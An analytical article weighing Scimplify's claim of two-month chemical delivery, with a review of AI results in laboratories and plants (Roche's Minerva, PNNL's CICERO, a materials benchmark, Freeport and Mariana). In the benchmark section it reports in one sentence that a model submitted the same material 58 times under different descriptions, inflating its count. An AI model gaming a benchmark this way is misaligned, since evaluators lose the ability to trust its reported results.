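The company has claimed most of these ordinary advantages itself. Srivastava told Indian Chemical News in June 2025 that Scimplify picks promising molecules and starts developing processes "well ahead of market demand", and its business model depends on idle factories. An older promotional article in The Hans India, *Scimplify is Revolutionizing Speciality Chemicals Research and Manufacturing*, puts its range at more than 2,000 products, and many of those orders would presumably need little new chemistry. The typical client VCCircle describes arrives with a material that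 already works in the laboratory. If the two months start after the customer has spent a year inventing and testing the material, the claim is much less surprising.

Scimplify can also get processes from other laboratories. In April 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the Indian Institute of Chemical Technology, a public laboratory in Hyderabad, to bring farm-chemical research to market, according to Krishi Jagran's *Scimplify and CSIR-IICT partner to accelerate agrochemical innovation* (2026). A process from the institute could save Scimplify months of development, though the institute's chemists would already have spent that time.

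SciNode can still do useful work by quickly finding the idle reactor and the old recipe, which gets harder as the network grows. In the invented schedule, a good search tool might make the zero in the factory row possible, but it would depend on audits people had already done.

### AI in the announcement and in the headlines

AI was a minor part of the funding announcement. In VCCircle's account of the company's statement, further development of SciNode comes last in the list of planned spending. Santhosh's quoted remarks are about technical expertise and manufacturing at scale, and Ananth's are about underused factories, science and quality systems. Evertiq covered the same round without mentioning AI or SciNode.

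Stanciuc's headline, by contrast, is about speeding up critical materials production "with AI", and The Next Web ran the article in its artificial intelligence section. But the passage on two-month delivery does not credit AI with the speed. A reader could easily infer from the headline that Santhosh did, though the article does not quote Santhosh saying so. In 2025 the company credited its speed to the flexibility that Chemical Weekly reported, not to AI.

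AI is also a common selling point among Scimplify's competitors. Mstack launched its Chemstack AI platform in September 2025 and promised shorter development times, according to eCommerceNews US's *Mstack launches Chemstack AI to speed up chemical manufacturing* (2025). Mstack's founder, Shreyans Chopra, said in OGN News' *Mstack launches AI native chemical synthesis platform* that traditional companies "simply can't innovate synthesis routes at the speed and scale necessary". Companies in this market have reason to promote their use of AI whether or not the software makes much difference.

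### Records that would test the claim

Scimplify could test the two-month claim with records that it almost certainly keeps. For every order in a given period, it would need the dates of the customer's first written requirement, the first delivery that met the specification, and the customer's approval. The list should include cancelled and unfinished orders, because leaving them out would make the average look faster. For each order, it should also give the material, the quantity, and whether Scimplify or the factory had made the compound before. Scimplify could replace customers' names with codes and have an outside auditor check a sample against invoices and shipping papers.

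Scimplify could test what SciNode contributes by randomly assigning similar new orders to teams with and without the AI functions, while letting both use the same factories and laboratories. It could then compare delivery times, staff hours and the share of first batches that passed. Comparing orders from before and after SciNode's introduction would be misleading, because the company has also more than doubled its factory network since March 2025 and changed much of what it sells.

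The test could be fairly small. If 70% of first batches normally pass and SciNode raised that to 85%, about 120 orders in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A company with more than 1,000 customers might manage that within a year, but a test of rare earths or tungsten alone would take longer because Scimplify probably has far fewer orders for them.

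## Tests of AI in chemical laboratories and plants

Scimplify has not published a test of SciNode, but other groups have tested AI on similar work. The strongest results are for choosing reaction conditions, where the drug company Roche reported doing in four weeks what had taken six months. Researchers have also used AI to help purify rare earths and lithium, though without a control group. Few measured results from working plants have been published.

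### Bayesian optimisation

Most of the laboratory studies rely on Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose which experiments are most worth running next. For example, a chemist precipitating a metal salt might be able to set the temperature from 20°C to 80°C in steps of 10°C, and the pH from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.5. That makes 63 combinations, and each could take a day to test.

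The chemist starts by testing four or five combinations spread across the range, and the best gives a yield of 72%. Software then fits a model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the yield of every untested combination and estimates how far off each prediction might be. The model relies on similar conditions giving similar yields, so the estimated error is fairly small near tested combinations and becomes very large far from them.

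The software next scores every untested combination. A common score is the expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best result so far, counting a worse result as zero:

EI = (μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − b) ÷ σ

Here μ is the predicted yield, σ is its uncertainty (one standard deviation) and b is the best yield so far. Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve at z, and φ is the curve's height there.

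| Untested combination | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50°C, pH 2.5 | 71% | ±1 | 0.1 points |
| 60°C, pH 2.5 | 74% | ±2 | 2.2 points |
| 70°C, pH 4 | 68% | ±10 | 2.3 points |

The software picks 70°C and pH 4, even though the predicted yield there is the lowest of the three. That prediction is so uncertain that there is about a one in nine chance of a yield above 80%, compared with about one in 700 at 60°C.

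If the trial gives 81%, the model raises its predictions for similar conditions, and the chemist tests those next. If it gives 55%, the model lowers them, and the chemist probably tries 60°C next. The chemist stops when no untested condition scores high enough to justify another day's work, perhaps after 15 trials instead of 63.

The method depends on the chemist choosing the right variables. If the yield depends mostly on how fast the reagent is added, software that varies only temperature and acidity may never find a good recipe.

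In *RECOB*, Xie, Wan and Chen (2026) compared ten search methods on 14 problems drawn from real experiments, including drug-type reactions and a lithium-ion battery electrolyte. Each method started with the same ten results and then chose 100 more trials, one at a time. The team repeated each comparison 20 times from different starting points. Methods that learned from earlier results generally did better than those that chose trials at random or spread them evenly.

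The contests needed about 280,000 trials, far too many to run in a laboratory, so models trained on the original data predicted the results. Some of these models were poor, and the worst explained only about a quarter of the variation in its data. But a second set of contests that used only real measurements ranked the methods in broadly the same order. None of the 14 problems involved separating metals.

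Random search is also a weak baseline, because chemists do not choose experiments at random. Shields, Doyle and colleagues made the best-known early comparison with people in 2021. They had expert chemists and an algorithm choose among reactions whose results were already recorded, and on average the algorithm needed fewer experiments than the chemists. Later studies have tested the method on larger problems, with robots running the reactions it chooses.

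### Four weeks against six months

*Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence* (Sin, Chau and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a system called Minerva at Roche and the Swiss university EPFL. Minerva uses Bayesian optimisation to plan up to 96 reactions at a time, which a robot then runs in the small wells of a plate.

The main experiment compared Minerva with chemists on a Suzuki coupling, a reaction that joins two carbon-based fragments and is very common in drug making. Manufacturers usually catalyze it with palladium. Nickel is about 3,000 times cheaper but produces more by-products. Chemists listed plausible catalysts, solvents, bases and temperatures, which made 88,000 combinations.

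Roche's chemists designed two plates and saw the results of the first before designing the second. Minerva then started without their data.

| Plates | How the reactions were chosen | Best yield |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | By chemists, with each reaction run twice | About 5% |
| 1 | By software, spread evenly across the combinations | 51% |
| 4 more | By Bayesian optimisation | 76% |

These yields are the product's share of the signal in an analytical instrument, a quick substitute for weighing purified product.

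The biggest jump, from 5% to 51%, came before the model had learned anything. Spreading 96 reactions across the whole range of conditions beat the chemists, who had kept some conditions fixed and chosen two nickel catalysts that proved less effective. Bayesian optimisation then added another 25 points. Minerva also had five plates and the chemists only two, so the chemists might have narrowed the gap with three more. Even so, a company could easily have abandoned this reaction after the chemists' plates, and Minerva showed that it worked.

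Minerva was also tested on a palladium-catalysed step in making a drug ingredient. Roche already had a high-yield process, but the product contained 3.8% of an impurity that was very hard to remove. Minerva searched 39,600 combinations of conditions in four rounds. The best conditions cut the impurity to under 0.5% when chemists repeated the reaction on a gram scale. The campaign took four weeks, while developing the original process had taken six months.

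The reported figures compare two efforts to develop the same reaction, and the second team started with an advantage. It knew that the reaction worked and which impurity to avoid, and it used its expertise to decide what Minerva should search. The original six months may also have included work that nobody had to repeat, such as developing the analytical tests. A fair comparison would have given two teams the same starting knowledge, equipment and deadline.

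The robot was probably as important as the algorithm. Four plates hold 384 reactions, which would take a chemist running four reactions a day by hand 96 working days. Scimplify would need similar equipment to get a similar gain.

Minerva also took about four weeks and four rounds on a nickel-catalysed step for another drug ingredient. The second round tested lower temperatures, and no yield exceeded 12%. By the fourth round, several combinations gave over 99%. There was no earlier campaign for comparison, but the result makes it less likely that the palladium case was a fluke.

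Going from six months to four weeks is a speed-up of about 6.5 times. In the hypothetical year-long order for a new compound described earlier, process development took 18 of the 52 weeks. If AI and robots sped up all of that work as much as they did at Roche, it would take less than three weeks, and the whole order would take about 37 weeks. That would save the customer 15 weeks, but delivery would still take more than eight months. The plant would also have to turn a recipe proven on grams into one that works on hundreds of kilograms, a step the Minerva work did not include.

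### Separating rare earths and battery metals

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory in Washington State, has tested AI on a kind of purification that Scimplify's partner factories could plausibly do. *Agentic workflow enables the recovery of critical materials from complex feedstocks* (Ritchhart, Allec and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CICERO that recovers metals by precipitation.

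CICERO consists of several AI agents, which are language models that plan work and operate software tools. Researchers first measure what a liquid contains. The agents then read published papers, decide which metal is worth recovering, propose cheap reagents and write a program for a robot to run 96 trials at once. A person moves the sample plate between instruments. The agents can then plan another round, using Bayesian optimisation if it seems useful.

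| Liquid | Metal recovered | Reagents | Purity, counting metals only | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oilfield wastewater | Magnesium | Sodium hydroxide | 99.4% | 86% |
| Dissolved samarium-cobalt magnets | Samarium | Sodium bicarbonate and sodium hydroxide | About 89% | Over 90% |
| Dissolved neodymium magnets | Neodymium and praseodymium, mixed | Sodium oxalate | Over 99% | 93% |

The samarium test shows the benefit of a second round most clearly. In the first round, the best product was 85% samarium, but only about 15% of the trials exceeded 40%. Bayesian optimisation then narrowed the range of conditions, and about 15% of the new trials exceeded 89%. Some of that rise was inevitable because the narrower search excluded bad conditions. The best purity improved much less than typical purity.

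The chemistry was familiar. Refiners already precipitate rare earths with oxalic acid, and manufacturers have long used alkali to recover magnesium from seawater. Ritchhart and colleagues say they wanted to find a suitable separation quickly for each liquid, not to invent new ones. Scimplify has a similar need when a customer brings in unfamiliar scrap.

PNNL's agents were much less successful at separating neodymium from praseodymium. After removing the iron, they reached a separation factor of up to 1.35. The magnet solution contained about four parts neodymium to one part praseodymium, so a single step at that factor would raise neodymium's share of the two from 80% to about 84%. Reaching 99% would take about 11 perfect steps. Workers would have to filter and redissolve the solid after each step, while in solvent extraction the liquids flow on to the next tank.

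The neodymium work took about three days. According to PNNL's *AI Speeds Selective and High-Yield Recovery of Critical Minerals from Industrial Waste* (2026), manual development can take months or years. But no team worked on the same liquids without AI, so the time saved is an estimate by the people who built the system. An experienced separation chemist would probably have tried oxalate on the magnets first and might have had a good result within a week or two. The estimate is more believable for a liquid with no obvious treatment.

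PNNL says years of in-house expertise made it possible to build CICERO in a few months. People had to correct the agents' plans. One plan called for too high a concentration of sodium oxalate, and one robot program left out the location of the waste bin. A chemist catches such errors easily, but a wrong concentration could ruin a batch in a factory. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, so a newer model might need less help.

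In the largest test, the team repeated the magnesium recovery at a thousand times the volume, with similar results. A well in a 96-well plate holds two millilitres at most, so the larger volume was probably no more than a couple of litres. Precipitation usually scales up more easily than a reaction that gives off a lot of heat, but filtering a tonne of fine solid and washing out the trapped impurities can still be slow.

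A plant has to dissolve the rare earths in scrap magnets before it can precipitate them. *A Review on Sustainable Recycling of NdFeB Waste* describes machine-learning models that predict how much of each metal the acid will extract, based on 24 inputs such as particle size and heating time. The recommended conditions were an hour at 95°C with 125 grams of solid per litre. A Scimplify engineer could use such a model to choose conditions for a first trial, though scrap from a different source might behave differently.

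AI has also helped with a battery chemical that takes much longer to test. In *Human-AI Synergy in Adaptive Active Learning for Continuous Lithium Carbonate Crystallization Optimization*, Mousavi Masouleh, Sanz and colleagues (2025) purified lithium carbonate by pumping liquid between two 400-millilitre reactors, one cold and one hot. Unlike most salts, lithium carbonate is less soluble in hot water, so it dissolves in the cold reactor and forms purer crystals in the hot one.

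The team could run only about four experiments a week. It trained models on the results and used them to generate new conditions to test. Experts then chose which conditions to try, changed the ranges and sometimes revised the question. They found that adjusting the temperature of the cold reactor removed much more magnesium. The process could then produce battery-grade material from feed with up to 6,000 parts per million of magnesium, while the industry usually accepts only a few hundred.

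Mousavi Masouleh and colleagues note that testing every combination of ten variables at two settings each would take 1,024 runs (2¹⁰). At four runs a week, that is almost five years. But few chemists would test every combination, because a standard fractional design can screen ten variables in 32 runs, or eight weeks, by testing a carefully chosen subset. The higher tolerance for magnesium is a useful result, but the experiment cannot show how much the models contributed to it, because the experts guided them throughout and no team worked without the models.

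Software that reduces the number of experiments saves the most time when each experiment is slow. At four runs a week, avoiding 30 runs saves seven and a half weeks. At Roche, where a robot ran 96 reactions at once, avoiding 30 would barely have changed the schedule. Scimplify's gain from this kind of software would therefore depend heavily on the material, and would be largest where tests take days, such as growing crystals or ageing battery cells.

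Several larger American projects have so far announced aims but no results. In July 2026 the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California said it would lead a project with the University of Southern California to recover metals from used lithium-ion batteries (Anderson, 2026, *SLAC to lead Genesis Mission AI project to recover critical metals*). The project is part of the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme to speed up research with AI. The researchers want to use AI agents to reduce the number of physical experiments (GovCIO, *What Battery Recycling Could Tell Us About AI’s Role in Experimentation*).

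Ames National Laboratory's *AI-Powered National Lab collaboration launches to secure U.S. critical minerals supply* describes a broader programme involving twelve national laboratories, including SLAC and PNNL. Northey (2026) reports in *DOE, Amazon team tap AI for mineral recycling effort* that Amazon is working with Ames to make battery graphite from discarded clothing and other waste. These projects show that the US government and a large company consider the approach worth funding. They could eventually provide better evidence than CICERO if they include a team working without AI for comparison.

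### From a proposed material to one that someone can make

AI can propose new materials much faster than chemists can make them. Discovered Materials, a San Francisco start-up, measured this gap for electrical insulators that conduct heat well. Chipmakers want these insulators because stacking memory on top of processors saves energy but traps heat.

For Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven language models searched for crystals that calculations predicted would be stable, be strong enough and conduct heat well. The models produced more than 500 candidates. The company also asked each model for a recipe to deposit its material as a thin film. Another language model graded the recipes against criteria written by experts, who also checked its grading.

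| Model | Would not attempt | Could attempt, but unlikely to work | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65 | 14 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 143 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 214 | 10 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 43 | 0 | 0 |

Only one of the 510 grades in the table was "plausible", and 91% were "would not attempt". The most common problem was that the recipe offered no reasonable way to form the intended crystal. Atoms that would be stable in one arrangement often settle first into another, or into a mixture of simpler compounds.

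EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* reported in October 2026 that the company was trying to make the one material with a plausible recipe but had not announced a result. The article used "new" to mean that nobody had recorded depositing the material as a thin film under the specified conditions, so some of the compounds may already have been known in other forms. The count of 500 also depends on the company's checks, because in an earlier run Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing it with larger repeating units.

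The benchmark is still a good reason to be cautious about claims based on the number of materials an AI system has proposed. However, it has little bearing on most of Scimplify's orders, because the company mostly makes known chemicals that already have working recipes. The benchmark would be more relevant if Scimplify used SciNode to design custom molecules, though organic chemists have far more published recipes to draw on than people who deposit unusual crystals.

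AI does much better when the laboratory already knows how to make the whole family of materials. *Navigating Ternary Doping in Li‐ion Cathodes With Closed‐Loop Multi‐Objective Bayesian Optimization* describes a search through about 15 million ways of adding small amounts of other elements to a battery electrode material, for which researchers made just under a thousand samples. The model's first batch of 64 recommendations included one that did much better on all four of the team's measures. Several others performed poorly, but this hardly mattered because the laboratory could test all 64 together.

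Scientists disagree about how much AI has achieved in materials research. 詹 (2026) reports in *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗* that Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics, has seen no major breakthrough in AI materials discovery in the past five or six years. Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystal structures in 2023, 380,000 of them stable, but a new material usually takes 10 to 20 years to go from the laboratory to engineering use. A Northwestern University professor was more optimistic, saying that an alloy that once took 20 years to develop might now take six months to three years.

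Chemists already know more than 100,000 metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that can trap gases. Jürgen Caro, a German chemist quoted in the same article, said the challenge is to get the existing ones to survive moisture and impurities, not to find another 100,000. This applies more directly to Scimplify because, if he is right, a company that is good at producing known materials has plenty of work, and AI that only proposes new ones will not help it much.

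### AI in working plants

A laboratory experiment can isolate the effect of AI on one step by keeping everything else the same. Reports from plants cover more of what matters to a customer, including worn equipment, changing raw materials and operators who ignore the software. But there is rarely an identical plant running without AI, so managers usually compare one period with another.

The copper producer Freeport-McMoRan tried AI at its mill in Bagdad, Arizona, which grinds ore and separates the copper minerals from it. According to McKinsey, metallurgists, operators and engineers spent about six months developing a model that recommended settings for the mill. After they began using it, copper production rose by 5% over several months. In one quarter the mill processed more than 85,000 tonnes of ore a day, 10% more than in the previous quarter, and the share of copper it recovered rose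 by one percentage point.

These figures are valuable because they come from production at a large plant, but they aren't quite consistent. If the mill processed 10% more ore of the same quality and recovered slightly more of the copper, production should have risen by about 11%, not 5%. The figures may cover different periods, or the ore may have contained less copper. Softer ore can also pass through a mill faster without any help from software. McKinsey sells advice on using AI, so it has a reason to choose a successful mine and a good quarter.

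A mill could test its model fairly cheaply by following the recommendations in randomly chosen weeks and ignoring them in the others. Over a few months, differences in ore between the two sets of weeks would roughly balance out. Such tests are rare, partly because managers may be reluctant to turn off a model that seems to be earning money.

Mariana Minerals, an American company, is using AI in a process closer to rare-earth refining. *Mariana Minerals resumes Copper One operations in Utah* (Mishra, 2026) reports that the company bought a copper mine and refinery in Utah in late 2025 and restarted the mine in April 2026. The refinery had kept running in the meantime. It dissolves copper from heaps of ore, purifies it by solvent extraction and uses an electric current to deposit the metal. Mariana's PlantOS software uses live data from the refinery to adjust the process and predict when equipment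 will need maintenance.

The published numbers are mostly targets. Pitts, in the mining publication Skillings, says Mariana aims to cut mining costs by 50% and refining costs by 30%. A second Skillings article says the company has already reported the 30% refining saving. That figure is probably a target, since Mariana had owned the site for only a few months when the mine restarted. *Copper One*, Mariana's own account on the website of a16z, one of its investors, also describes lower refining costs as a goal.

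Investors evidently find the plan convincing. Mariana raised $310 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *Mariana Minerals raises $310m to run AI mines in the US*). That is more than 12 times Scimplify's round, and it shows how expensive it is to own the plant that the software controls. Mishra reports that Mariana wants to raise copper production to 50,000 tonnes a year. Actual output and cost per tonne would be much better evidence for PlantOS than the funding.

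Even a good result in Utah would only partly carry over to rare earths. Copper extractants take up copper far more readily than iron, so a copper plant usually needs only a few stages. A rare-earth plant needs dozens, and an adjustment at one end can take hours to affect the product. Software that correctly predicted the effect could keep an operator from making a second adjustment too early. Such software may be more useful in a rare-earth plant than in a copper refinery, but accurate predictions are also harder to make there.

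Most of Scimplify's partner factories are a poor fit for this kind of AI. The Bagdad mill and the Utah refinery make one product around the clock, which gives a model thousands of hours of similar data. A partner factory might make 12 batches of a battery additive and then switch to a pesticide ingredient, leaving a model only 12 results to learn from. The separation plants that Scimplify hopes to build in the United States would run continuously, so they could use plant-control software much as Mariana does, once they had collected enough data for a model to be useful.
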